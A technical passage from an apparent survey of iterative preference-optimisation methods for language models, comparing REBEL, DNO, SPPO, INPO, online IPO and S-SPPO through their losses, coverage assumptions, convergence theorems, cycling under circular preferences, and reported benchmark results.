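ẑ = σ((1/η) [log(π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x))])

The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

L_DNO(π) = E[−z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)]

Rosset and colleagues write η for the KL weight, not the step size, and use win probabilities as rewards. Their version halves both numbers inside the sigmoids, which changes how much weight the loss gives different errors but not its exact solution.

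For a fixed z, the derivative of the loss with respect to ẑ is −z/ẑ + (1 − z)/(1 − ẑ), which is zero only at ẑ = z. Because the sigmoid is one-to-one, the inputs to the two sigmoids must then be equal, which is the same condition as in REBEL. The exponential update satisfies this condition for every pair at once, so it also minimises this loss.

In the example, z for a against b is σ(0.333) = 0.583, which the exact update also predicts. Annotators prefer a to b with probability 0.9, and a Bradley–Terry model trained only on this pair would fit that probability. DNO instead fits the difference between two averages over the policy's responses.

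Noisy targets are harder to handle with this loss, because the average of a sigmoid is generally not the sigmoid of the average. Suppose we estimate the reward difference between a and b by judging each once against the same random opponent. The estimates still average 0.333, but the cross-entropy loss on this pair is lowest at a log-ratio difference of about 0.255, nearly a quarter too small. The exact loss therefore needs accurate rewards. Rosset and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and their practical variant trains on pairs with a clear winner instead.

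### When the regression is imperfect

A trained network never fits its targets perfectly. Gao and colleagues measure the error by its average square, which they assume is at most ε in every round:

E[((1/η) [log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π_{t+1}(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x))] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y')])²] ≤ ε

This average covers only responses like those in the training data, so the fit can be poor on individual responses. Earlier analyses assumed an accurate fit everywhere, which is much more than supervised learning usually achieves. For the average-case assumption to hold with a small ε, the network must be flexible enough to represent the reward differences, and the training data must contain enough pairs. If the differences in log-probability and in reward are both linear in the same d features, the error shrinks roughly as d divided by the number of pairs.

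The other important quantity is *coverage*. For a comparison policy π*, it is the largest ratio

C = max over x and y of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)

If the comparison policy gives some response 50 times as often as the base distribution does, and no response more often than that relative to μ, then C = 50. REBEL's Theorem 1 concerns a fixed reward. Its proof shows that over T rounds, the average reward of the comparison policy exceeds that of the trained policies by at most

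2A·√(log|Y|/T) + √(10·C·ε)

A bounds the fitted rewards minus their average under the current policy. At least one trained policy does as well as this average, so it meets the same bound. The result also assumes a uniform starting policy and a suitable step size.

The proof uses the fact that, whatever the regression produces, π_{t+1} is the exact exponential update of π_t for its own implicit reward. The earlier regret argument therefore applies unchanged to the implicit rewards and gives the first term. The second term accounts for the difference between the implicit and true rewards.

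To bound that difference, the proof splits the squared error on pairs into three parts: the variance of the reward error under π_t, its variance under μ, and the squared difference between its averages under π_t and μ. All three are nonnegative and sum to at most ε, so each is at most ε. Moving from responses drawn from μ to those drawn from the comparison policy multiplies the squared error by at most C.

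This also explains why one response in each pair comes from the current policy. An exponential update raises a response's probability only if its reward is above the policy's average, so the fitted reward must be accurate on the policy's own responses as well. Both responses can come from other sources if those sources cover the current policy, but the bound then worsens by another coverage factor.

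### Covering every possible opponent

The extension to general preferences replaces r with r_t and bounds the duality gap of the average policy π̄:

gap(π̄) ≤ 4A·√(log|Y|/T) + 2√(10·C_μ·ε)

With perfect regression, the last term is zero and A is at most 1, which recovers the bound for exact updates. The formula resembles Theorem 1, but C_μ is far more demanding than C. Matching one good policy on a fixed reward only requires data that cover that policy. A minimax winner must at least tie with every competitor, so C_μ is the largest coverage ratio over all competing policies. If every policy counts as a competitor, C_μ equals one divided by the smallest probability that μ gives to any response.

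For three responses and a uniform μ, C_μ is 3. Keeping the regression's contribution to the gap at 0.1 requires ε of about 0.00008, or a typical error of 0.009 in each reward difference. With a shared random opponent for each pair, as above, this takes about 10,000 triples in the first round. The requirement is probably pessimistic, since the theorem allows the errors to have the same direction in every round, while independent errors would largely cancel.

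For a language model, C_μ over all possible replies is enormous, but the proof also bounds each opponent's margin in terms of that opponent's own coverage ratio. If an opponent gives no response more than 1,000 times as often as μ does, keeping the regression's contribution to its margin below 0.05 requires a typical error of 0.0005, with rewards between −1 and 1. A neural network trained on noisy comparisons is unlikely to be that accurate. The theorem is more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting how well a particular run will do.

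#### What goes wrong without coverage

Suppose the policy in the three-option example chooses option a 99.9% of the time and options b and c 0.05% each. The true reward of c is about 0.2, the highest, but the regression estimates it as −0.2 while getting the rewards of a and b right. When both responses in each pair are drawn from the policy, c appears in only about one pair in 1,000, so the average squared error is 0.00016. The regression looks nearly perfect, yet the update makes c less likely when it should make it more likely. If this error recurs, the policy settles on always choosing a, even though c beats a. The reward model in the three-action experiment probably failed in much the same way, so removing the separate model does not solve the problem.

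Similar errors can ruin ordinary offline training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reports an experiment in which a one-billion-parameter model learned to summarise posts from a fixed set of comparisons. With a standard KL weight of 0.05, DPO's win rate against a baseline was 55.8% after one pass through the data and 38.0% after four. With a weight of 0.005, it was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four. A variant of DPO with a much stronger penalty on responses that the reference policy rarely gives reached 48.0% and 51.6% after four passes with the same two weights, respectively. The paper attributes DPO's decline to an implicit reward that can be accurate on the training responses but badly wrong on others. A weakly restrained policy then moves towards the responses whose implicit rewards are too high.

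#### Is such broad coverage necessary?

Gao and colleagues conjecture that general preferences require the stronger kind of coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* partly confirms this for offline training. It constructs two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner to within a factor of two, but no algorithm can guarantee an expected duality gap below 1/8 on both, however many comparisons it has.

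For example, suppose the stored comparisons involve only responses a and b, which tie. A third response, c, may lose to a three times out of four and always beat b, which makes "always a" a minimax winner. Or the roles of a and b may be swapped, which makes "always b" a minimax winner. The stored comparisons are the same in both cases because they never include c. For any policy, in at least one of the two cases, some response beats it at least 58% of the time.

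But the same paper gives an offline method that doesn't need data covering every competitor. Its regression is modelled on REBEL's, and its duality gap is small if every policy has a nearly best opponent among those that the reference policy covers. Unsampled rival responses do no harm if some sampled response is about as hard to beat.

The impossibility result also concerns a fixed dataset, whereas REBEL collects new responses in every round. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study DPO with a fresh batch of on-policy pairs in each round. If the batches are large enough, each update moves the policy closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of e then grows only as log(1/e), whereas for any method that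 samples only from the initial policy, it grows as 1/e² in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

This result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, log-linear policies and a fixed target. With circular preferences, on-policy sampling can make coverage worse, because a policy moving towards response *a* produces less and less of response *c*, which it has to move towards next. No one has shown that coverage improves in the same way when the target moves.

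### What DNO's theorem guarantees

DNO's Theorem 1 is about a single round. It measures how far the trained policy π_{t+1} is from the exact update π*_{t+1} in *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With N training pairs, the average over prompts of the squared distance is at most of order

C_t · R_max² · log(|Π|/δ) / N

with probability 1 − δ. Four times as many pairs therefore halve the typical distance. The theorem relies on these conditions:

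- The set Π of policies that the network can represent contains the exact update (*realizability*). If it doesn't, more data cannot remove the remaining error.
- No policy in the set changes the log-probability of any response by more than R_max relative to π_t. One can measure this during training.
- The coverage coefficient C_t is finite. It compares the squared error in log-ratio differences on pairs drawn from the exact and trained policies with the squared error on the training pairs.

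The coverage condition is milder than REBEL's because the exact update makes no response more than e^η times as likely as it was under the current policy, or about 2.7 times at η = 1. On-policy pairs therefore represent the updated policy well, and Rosset and colleagues recommend sampling from the current policy or one close to it.

The theorem's guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Rosset and colleagues expect, without proving it, that the distances from each round add up as extra error on top of SPO's guarantee for the average policy, but this is false in general. In the example above, where the policy gives a 99.9% of the time, an error in the reward of c changes the next policy by only 0.0002 in total variation distance. This distance shrinks as c becomes rarer, and the sum over infinitely many rounds is about 0.001. The policy still converges to "always a", which has a duality gap of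 0.4. A guarantee for the average policy has to control errors on rare responses, and REBEL's analysis does this through the demanding coefficient C_μ.

Rosset and colleagues also show that an exact update never produces a policy that loses to the previous one. The update maximises l(π,π_t) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_t). This objective is zero when π = π_t, so its maximum is at least zero, and the new policy's margin over the old one is at least (1/η)·KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). In the first round of the running example, π₂ beats π₁ in 51.1% of comparisons.

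They call this monotonic improvement, but it doesn't establish progress towards the minimax winner when preferences are circular. A policy that switches from one best response to the next also beats its predecessor every time, yet it keeps returning to where it started.

### REBEL's experiments

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL in 2024 on models that are small and old by current standards. The rewards came from fixed models that score one response at a time, sometimes with an added penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Because these rewards did not depend on win rates against the current policy, the experiments test the regression method but not its version for general preferences. Gao and colleagues leave open whether a preference model would bring further gains.

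#### Summarising forum posts

The first experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Gao and colleagues started from models of three sizes that had already learned to imitate these summaries. They sampled two summaries of each post from the current policy, scored them with a reward model of the same size as the policy, and trained on the difference, with η = 1. GPT-4 then compared the final models' summaries with the human ones on 600 test posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

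| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not reported |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task. It trains a second network to predict rewards and limits each update by clipping changes in probability. REBEL did about three points better than PPO on the two smaller models without the second network, though its policies moved slightly further from the starting model. At the largest size, the difference is well within the variation between runs, and the PPO figure comes from an earlier study.

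Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison because it also used fresh pairs from the current policy and the same reward model, but its loss used only which summary scored higher. REBEL's advantage of seven or eight points suggests that the size of the reward difference is useful information. DPO without fresh pairs did even worse, which is consistent with the results on sampling from up-to-date policies.

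#### Three rounds with Llama-3-8B

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 64,000 prompts for three rounds. Each round, the current model wrote five responses to every prompt, a fixed reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed the training pair. DPO trained for a single round on the same data as REBEL's first. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers with a baseline's, and MT-Bench has GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions out of ten:

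| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

The first round brought most of the gain. The second raised the AlpacaEval score slightly but lowered the other two, and the third lowered all three. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the training prompts, since it saw the same ones in every round. Kim and colleagues also report that existing methods can get worse with more rounds, but that their on-policy versions of DPO and of reward-difference regression improved steadily.

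The step sizes may also explain the small change in the third round. Gao and colleagues set η to 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. In the first round, a reward difference of only 0.01 requires the log-ratios to differ by 10,000, which no usable language model could reach. Training must have stopped long before the policy fitted its targets, so the number of gradient steps and the learning rate determined how far the policy moved. By the third round, the same reward difference required the log-ratios to differ by only 1. Smaller targets could explain the small change in that round, but not why the Arena-Hard score had already fallen in the second.

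The training pairs also departed from the theory. The proof needs two independent responses, but the best and worst of the same five are not independent. Good responses are also underrepresented among the worst of five, since a response that beats 90% of the policy's output is about 2,000 times less likely to be the worst of five than to be a single random sample. Because of these pairs and the unreachable targets, the scores are weak evidence of how well REBEL's theorems describe language-model training.

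## Losses that avoid estimating the win rate

REBEL and DNO fit the policy to differences in the policy-dependent reward r_t, and estimating that reward well takes many judgments for each prompt. Three methods published in 2024 need fewer judgments. SPPO fits each response separately to a rough estimate of its win rate. INPO and online IPO don't estimate the win rate. They train on single comparisons, which works only if both responses come from the current policy.

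### SPPO: one response at a time

The exponential update gives an equation for every response:

log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = η · r_t(x,y) − log Z_t(x)

REBEL and DNO get rid of log Z_t by subtracting the equation for a second response. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* keeps the single equation and, in this notation, simply sets log Z_t to zero. The loss is then

L_SPPO(π) = E[(log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η · r_t(x,y))²]

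with y sampled from π_t. The paper uses win rates, so its target is η' times the win rate minus one half, where η' = 2η, and its constant for the normaliser is η'/2. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more should gain. In practice, SPPO samples K responses to a prompt and averages a preference model's probabilities over all K to estimate each win rate.

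#### When the constant is accurate

Because the policy's average reward against itself is zero, log Z_t is never negative, and for small steps it is about η²/2 times the variance of the rewards. In the first round of the three-option example, with η = 1, log Z_t is 0.011. Ignoring it makes little difference there, since the policy that minimises SPPO's loss chooses option a 40.2% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the exact update.

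With large steps, the correct constant depends on the preferences. The SPPO paper derives it for two extreme cases with a large number of responses. If a coin flip decides the winner of each pair, every response wins about half its comparisons and the correct constant is η'/2. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, it is log((e^η' − 1)/η'). At η' = 1, this second constant is 0.54, close to the 0.5 that SPPO uses. At η' = 1,000, the value in the paper's experiments, it is 993, but SPPO uses 500.

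With the correct constant, only responses that win more than 99.3% of their comparisons should become more likely. The exact update would give a response with a 90% win rate a target of −93, but SPPO gives it +400. Reaching +400 would mean making the response e^400 times as likely, which is impossible unless its current probability is below e^(−400). As with REBEL's largest step sizes, training must stop long before the policy fits such targets.

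At π = π_t, where training starts, the log-ratio is zero, so a gradient step raises log π(y|x) in proportion to the estimated win rate minus one half. This is an ordinary policy gradient with the win rate as the reward. For responses sampled from π_t, subtracting a different constant would change the noise in the first step but not its average, which is why the paper argues that the constant need not be exact. But its experiments train on the best and worst of five responses, where the constant does affect the average step.

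The paper's convergence theorem applies when the loss uses the exact normaliser, the network can represent every update, and the step size shrinks like 1/√T. The gap of the average policy then also falls like 1/√T, as it does for SPO. The theorem doesn't cover replacing the normaliser with the constant or using a step size of 1,000.

#### What a pairwise loss leaves open

Suppose the annotator has picked a winner from one pair. Let u_w and u_l be the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, each divided by η'. If SPPO uses this verdict as the win rate, its loss for the pair is

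(u_w − 1/2)² + (u_l + 1/2)² = ½(u_w − u_l − 1)² + ½(u_w + u_l)²

The first term on the right is a pairwise loss and depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. The second penalises moving both responses in the same direction. Without it, u_w = −2 and u_l = −3 would fit as well as 1/2 and −1/2, even though the winner has become less likely. The SPPO paper describes this as a real danger when each prompt supplies only one pair, and cites evidence that DPO lowers the loser's probability while hardly changing the winner's.

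In theory, the danger disappears with enough pairs, because the exponential update is the only solution of the exact pairwise loss. SPPO is somewhat less exact but gives more control over responses with few comparisons.

### INPO: one comparison per pair

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, drop the win-rate estimate altogether. Their method, INPO, samples two responses from π_t, asks for one verdict, and trains the winner's log-ratio to exceed the loser's by a fixed amount. Leaving out a KL penalty that the full method adds, write g(y) for log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)), and let v be 1 if y wins and −1 if y' wins. The loss is

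L_INPO(π) = E[(g(y) − g(y') − η · v)²]

Zhang and colleagues use η for the KL weight, so in their formula the fixed amount is 1/(2η).

#### Why a single verdict is enough

The ideal loss would replace v with r_t(y) − r_t(y'). If we expand both squares, the terms in g alone are identical, and the terms without g don't affect the minimiser. The two losses can therefore have different minimisers only if the products of g with the target differ.

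1. In INPO's loss, the product is (g(y) − g(y')) · v. Averaging over the annotator's noise replaces v with the margin l(y,y').
2. Hold y fixed and average over y'. Since y' comes from π_t, the margin averages to r_t(y), and the part with g(y) contributes E[g(y) · r_t(y)].
3. Hold y' fixed and average over y. Swapping the responses changes the margin's sign, so it averages to −r_t(y'). The part with −g(y') therefore contributes the same amount again, for a total of 2E[g · r_t].
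4. In the ideal loss, g(y) · r_t(y) and g(y') · r_t(y') also contribute 2E[g · r_t]. The mixed products, such as g(y) · r_t(y'), average to E[g] · E[r_t] because the two draws are independent. This is zero, since the policy's average reward is zero.

The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, and the exponential update minimises both. The same cancellation lets a least-squares reward model recover r_t from on-policy pairs.

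The three-option example shows where the averaging takes place. In the first round, with η = 1, verdicts on a against b average 0.8, but the exact update needs a difference of only 0.333. Comparisons with c lower the fitted difference to that value. If the data contained only the pair a and b, the policy would learn 0.8.

INPO needs fewer judgments because its regression averages over them, instead of estimating each win rate separately. Language-model training often has only one pair of responses per prompt, so the regression has to rely on comparisons of similar responses to other prompts, and the result depends on how the network generalises.

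#### Why the two responses must share a source

Steps 2 and 3 need each response to be compared with an opponent sampled from π_t. Suppose instead that y comes from the uniform policy but y' is always a, perhaps because a person wrote it. The data then compare a with b, with c and, uninformatively, with itself. The regression estimates that c's reward is 0.2 higher than a's and that b's is 0.8 lower. Under the uniform policy, the correct differences from a are −0.267 for c and −0.333 for b. The trained policy would favour c, although a has the highest reward.

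In this example, the regression finds the right update against an opponent that always gives the response a. When both sources produce varied responses, the fitted score of a response combines its margins against the two sources, with weights that depend on how often each source produces that response. The result is generally not an exponential update against either source.

When both responses are independent draws from one other source, each response gains probability according to its win rate against that source, just as it does with a reward model fitted to a replay buffer. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this update for any sampling distribution.

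### Online IPO: a fixed reference

Online IPO uses the same regression but keeps one reference policy throughout. It builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), an offline method that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023 to raise the win rate against a fixed source of responses, with a KL penalty of weight τ. IPO's loss is the average of

(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ))²

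Drawing responses from a fixed distribution is a weakness even with unlimited data. Chen, He and colleagues prove that for every sampling distribution, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank the Condorcet winner first.

Calandriello and colleagues instead draw both responses from the current policy at every gradient step, but do not differentiate through the sampling. By the averaging argument, the expected gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which the policy is trained to beat a frozen copy of itself under the KL penalty. Training with squared error can therefore converge only to the equilibrium of the penalised game. When a preference model supplies a probability p instead of a verdict, they weight the loss for "y wins" by p and the loss for "y' wins" by 1 − p, which removes the annotator's noise without changing the minimiser.

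Small gradient steps matter here because the policy may not converge if an engineer collects a large batch and minimises the loss completely before sampling again. For the circle of three voter groups and a uniform reference policy, the stability conditions of Chen, He and colleagues imply that this procedure converges from any start if τ is above about 0.144. If τ is below about 0.096, a policy that starts near the equilibrium moves away from it and keeps oscillating.

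INPO's full method lies between a fixed and a fully refreshed reference, because its KL penalty replaces π_t in the log-ratios with a blend of π_t and π_ref. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the blend gave π_ref a weight of one third on the logarithmic scale, and their main KL weight on each update was 0.005. On the voter circle, exact updates with that blend oscillate whenever the KL weight is below about 0.13. The actual runs may have avoided oscillation only because the policy never came close to its target, which was a gap of 100 between the log-ratios of winner and loser.

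If the reference is reset to the current policy in every round, as in SPPO, exact updates spiral away from the equilibrium of this circle at any fixed step size. This doesn't contradict SPO's guarantee, which is about the average policy. When the responses have a consistent order, the same updates concentrate all probability on the best response. Chen, He and colleagues call this collapse, but the resulting policy is the minimax winner of the game without a KL penalty, so it is a failure only if the developer wants varied answers.

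They checked these patterns on tables of preferences among four responses, built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random, such as helpfulness, and compared the two on it. This produced 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order. Over 3,000 rounds, policies for the cyclic tables fluctuated more, on average, when the reference followed the policy more closely or the steps were larger. The runs iterated the exact formula and trained no language model, so they show what would happen with full minimisation, which real training may never reach.

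### The experiments of 2024

Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on summarising articles, using a 770-million-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Across three runs per method, online IPO's summaries beat those of online DPO 60.8% of the time and those of a conventional policy-gradient method 79.1% of the time.

#### SPPO

The SPPO paper started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the annotator. It split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, one for each round. The model wrote five responses to every prompt, and training used the ones with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

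| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |

SPPO was the only method that improved in every round, but its lead over DPO depends on the implementation. A public model from the company Snorkel, trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting point and with the same annotator, scored 26.4%.

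IPO beat SPPO in the last round when PairRM judged the finished models. PairRM also defined the preferences in training, so this comparison is closer than the benchmarks to the game that the methods were trying to solve. The SPPO paper suggests that IPO may have exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers, since IPO's responses averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's averaged 2,163. If so, SPPO may have scored better on the benchmarks partly because it followed a flawed annotator less closely.

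In one ablation, estimating win rates from only the two selected responses gave 28.3% after three rounds, almost the same as the 28.5% from using all five. More precise estimates apparently added little. The experiment didn't show that five-way comparisons are unnecessary, though, because PairRM still compared all five responses to select the pair.

#### INPO

Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B that had learned only from example answers. They also trained for three rounds with new prompts in each, and compared two annotators, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model that reads both responses together:

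| Method | Annotator | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

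INPO did best, leading DPO by nine points on AlpacaEval when both used the reward model. A scalar reward can't produce circular preferences, so that lead must come from something else, such as the squared loss or the moving reference. Switching INPO to the preference model added five points. This gain could come from circular preferences or from more accurate annotation, since Zhang and colleagues note that the preference model scores higher on a test of such models.

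INPO's lead over SPPO also depended on the starting model. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, INPO reached 41.8% on AlpacaEval and SPPO reached 39.2%. Removing INPO's penalty for diverging from the original model lowered the main AlpacaEval result from 42.6% to 41.6%, and Arena-Hard from 37.8% to 36.5%.

INPO's proof requires independently sampled training pairs, but its experiments, like REBEL's, did not use them. Each prompt had eight responses, and a knockout tournament of 11 comparisons picked the best and the worst. If the annotator ranks responses consistently, the best of eight nearly always comes from the better half of the policy's output and the worst from the worse half. A policy can then fit almost every pair by raising all responses in the better half by the same amount and lowering all those in the worse half equally, without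 distinguishing a response that beats 80% of the others from one that beats 95%.

Zhang and colleagues also discarded pairs in which the tournament's loser beat its winner in a final comparison. With a noisy annotator, this removes the verdicts that would show a preference is weak, so a response that wins 60% of the time would appear to always win. The scores are therefore only weak evidence for the regression in the proof.

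### Confident labels on near-identical responses

SPPO trains the policy to match estimated win rates, so it also fits the annotator's mistakes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often reports a large preference between responses that mean almost the same thing, even when their text-similarity score is above 0.9 out of 1. SPPO then trains the policy to make one near-copy much more likely than the other. They argue that fitting such labels makes SPPO degenerate over successive rounds.

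Their main remedy shrinks the target when the two responses are similar. If S is the similarity and P̂ the estimated win rate, the new target uses

1/2 + (1 − S) · (P̂ − 1/2)

At S = 0.9, an estimated win rate of 90% becomes 54%, and SPPO's target falls from 400 to 40. A second term in the loss pushes apart the network's internal representations of the two responses, so that the model can still distinguish them despite the weaker labels.

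For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results over three rounds were:

| Benchmark | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| MT-Bench | S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |

S-SPPO also reached 41.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.8% for SPPO under the same judge. It needed little extra computation, since preparing the training pairs took about 95 seconds per round instead of 90.

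"Degeneration" is a strong word for SPPO's declines. Its Arena-Hard score fell by only 1.2 points, and with 500 prompts, the sampling error of one score near 30% is about two points. On Mistral-7B, its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.7% to 23.3% between the first and third rounds. The evidence about the cause is also indirect, because the ablation used AlpacaEval, where SPPO's score was rising anyway. With a different judge, SPPO scored 44.8% on that benchmark. Shrinking the targets alone raised the score to 46.2%, separating the representations alone raised it to 45.2%, and doing both raised it to 47.5%. These results don't show whether confident labels caused the declines on the other two benchmarks.

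Shrinking the targets also changes the game. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that if the rule applies to each comparison separately, swapping two responses still swaps the result, so a minimax winner exists and the usual guarantee for the average policy holds. However, this guarantee concerns the minimax winner of the altered preferences. Their implementation also differs slightly from the case they prove, because it applies the rule to a response's average win rate.

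That is an improvement if preferences between similar responses are noise, but a small change in wording can also correct a serious error. Suppose that a and b in the three-option example have a similarity of 0.5, while c resembles neither. The margin of a over b shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, and the minimax winner changes from (2/7, 1/7, 4/7) to (2/5, 1/5, 2/5). If the original preferences were right, response a beats this new policy 54% of the time. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a single negation sign can reverse the meaning of a mathematical answer, but reply that their rule can only weaken an update, not reverse it. S-SPPO scored 78.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, slightly above SPPO's 78.2%.

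## Averaged policies and last policies

SPO's guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies produced in training, but developers normally release only the last one. The two can differ greatly when preferences are circular. Under exact exponential updates, the policy circles the minimax winner at a growing distance, while the average of the policies settles close to the winner.

### Policies that circle

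The table continues the running example with exact updates, starting from the uniform policy with η = 1. The example's minimax winner is (0.286, 0.143, 0.571). Each row is a round in which one response reached a peak, and the win rates show how often the strongest single response beats each policy.

| Round | Latest policy (a, b, c) | Best opponent's win rate | Average policy so far (a, b, c) | Best opponent's win rate |
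|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60, 0.06, 0.34 | 54.7% | 0.50, 0.19, 0.31 | 54.4% |
| 24 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.86 | 63.8% | 0.36, 0.07, 0.56 | 52.2% |
| 36 | 0.17, 0.55, 0.28 | 69.2% | 0.27, 0.14, 0.59 | 51.0% |
| 44 | 0.77, 0.03, 0.19 | 57.1% | 0.33, 0.16, 0.51 | 51.4% |
| 69 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.95 | 67.8% | 0.32, 0.11, 0.57 | 51.1% |
| 84 | 0.12, 0.74, 0.14 | 78.0% | 0.27, 0.15, 0.58 | 50.8% |
| 92 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 58.6% | 0.30, 0.16, 0.54 | 51.1% |

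The policy moves from a to c to b and back to a. The peaks get higher with each cycle, and the peak for a rises from 60% to 77% to 90%.

The average does well because SPO's regret bound limits each response's total reward over the rounds. In these 92 rounds, no total exceeded 1.95, since each response's gains in some rounds cancelled its losses in others. The bound doesn't limit the reward in any single round, so it doesn't guarantee that the latest policy is good.

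A short calculation shows that the latest policy actually gets worse. Suppose the minimax winner π* gives every response some probability. Then every response ties with π*. None can beat it, and if one lost to it, π* would have a positive average margin against itself, which is impossible. Inserting the exponential update into the KL divergence gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) + log Z_t − η · l(π*, π_t)

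The last term is zero because π* ties with everything, and log Z_t is positive unless all the rewards are equal, so the divergence grows in every round. In the example it rises from 0.14 to 0.47 by round 40 and 1.11 by round 100. A smaller η slows the drift but never reverses it. Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that exponential updates drift away from such an equilibrium in zero-sum games generally, towards policies that almost never use some of the options. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one of several results showing that common no-regret methods can cycle or behave chaotically even in simple games.

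If some responses are clearly bad, π* beats any policy that still gives them. The last term then pulls the policy toward π* at first, but the drift outweighs this pull once those responses have nearly vanished. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy has nothing to circle around, and with small enough steps the last policy converges to that response.

### Beating the previous policy

Rosset and colleagues' guarantee that an exact update never loses to its predecessor can be sharpened into an equation. The update sets log(π_{t+1}/π_t) equal to η·r_t − log Z_t. Averaging both sides over π_{t+1}, then over π_t, and subtracting gives

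l(π_{t+1}, π_t) = (1/η) · [KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})]

The right-hand side is positive whenever the policy changes, so every new policy wins more than half its comparisons with the one before.

Every update behind the table produces a policy that beats the previous one, but a later policy can still lose to a much earlier one. The round 36 policy wins only 41.8% of its comparisons with the round 7 policy and 47.2% with the untrained uniform policy. The round 84 policy wins only 31% against the round 44 policy.

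The guarantee is more meaningful when the preferences come from a scalar score. The update then multiplies each probability by a factor that rises with the score, so every new policy beats all the earlier ones. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO converges only on average and that deploying the mixture is unrealistic. They argue that monotonic improvement, together with validation data for choosing the best policy, removes the concern in practice, but monotonic improvement doesn't remove it when preferences are circular.

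### Deploying the mixture

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* argues against deploying the mixture itself because all the past models would have to be stored and run. Storage is the more serious obstacle, since only one randomly drawn model has to write each reply. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing the models from the 1,760 rounds that Gao and colleagues' bound requires for the three-option example would take about 28 terabytes.

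Averaging the models' parameters takes fewer resources than mixing their policies, but it gives a different policy. In the running example, where each response has its own adjustable number, averaging those numbers over the first 36 rounds gives (0.240, 0.085, 0.676). Response b beats this policy 53.9% of the time, while the best opponent of the true mixture wins 51.0% of the time. Munos and colleagues' Nash-EMA method trains against a policy whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters, and this policy only approximates a mixture of past policies.

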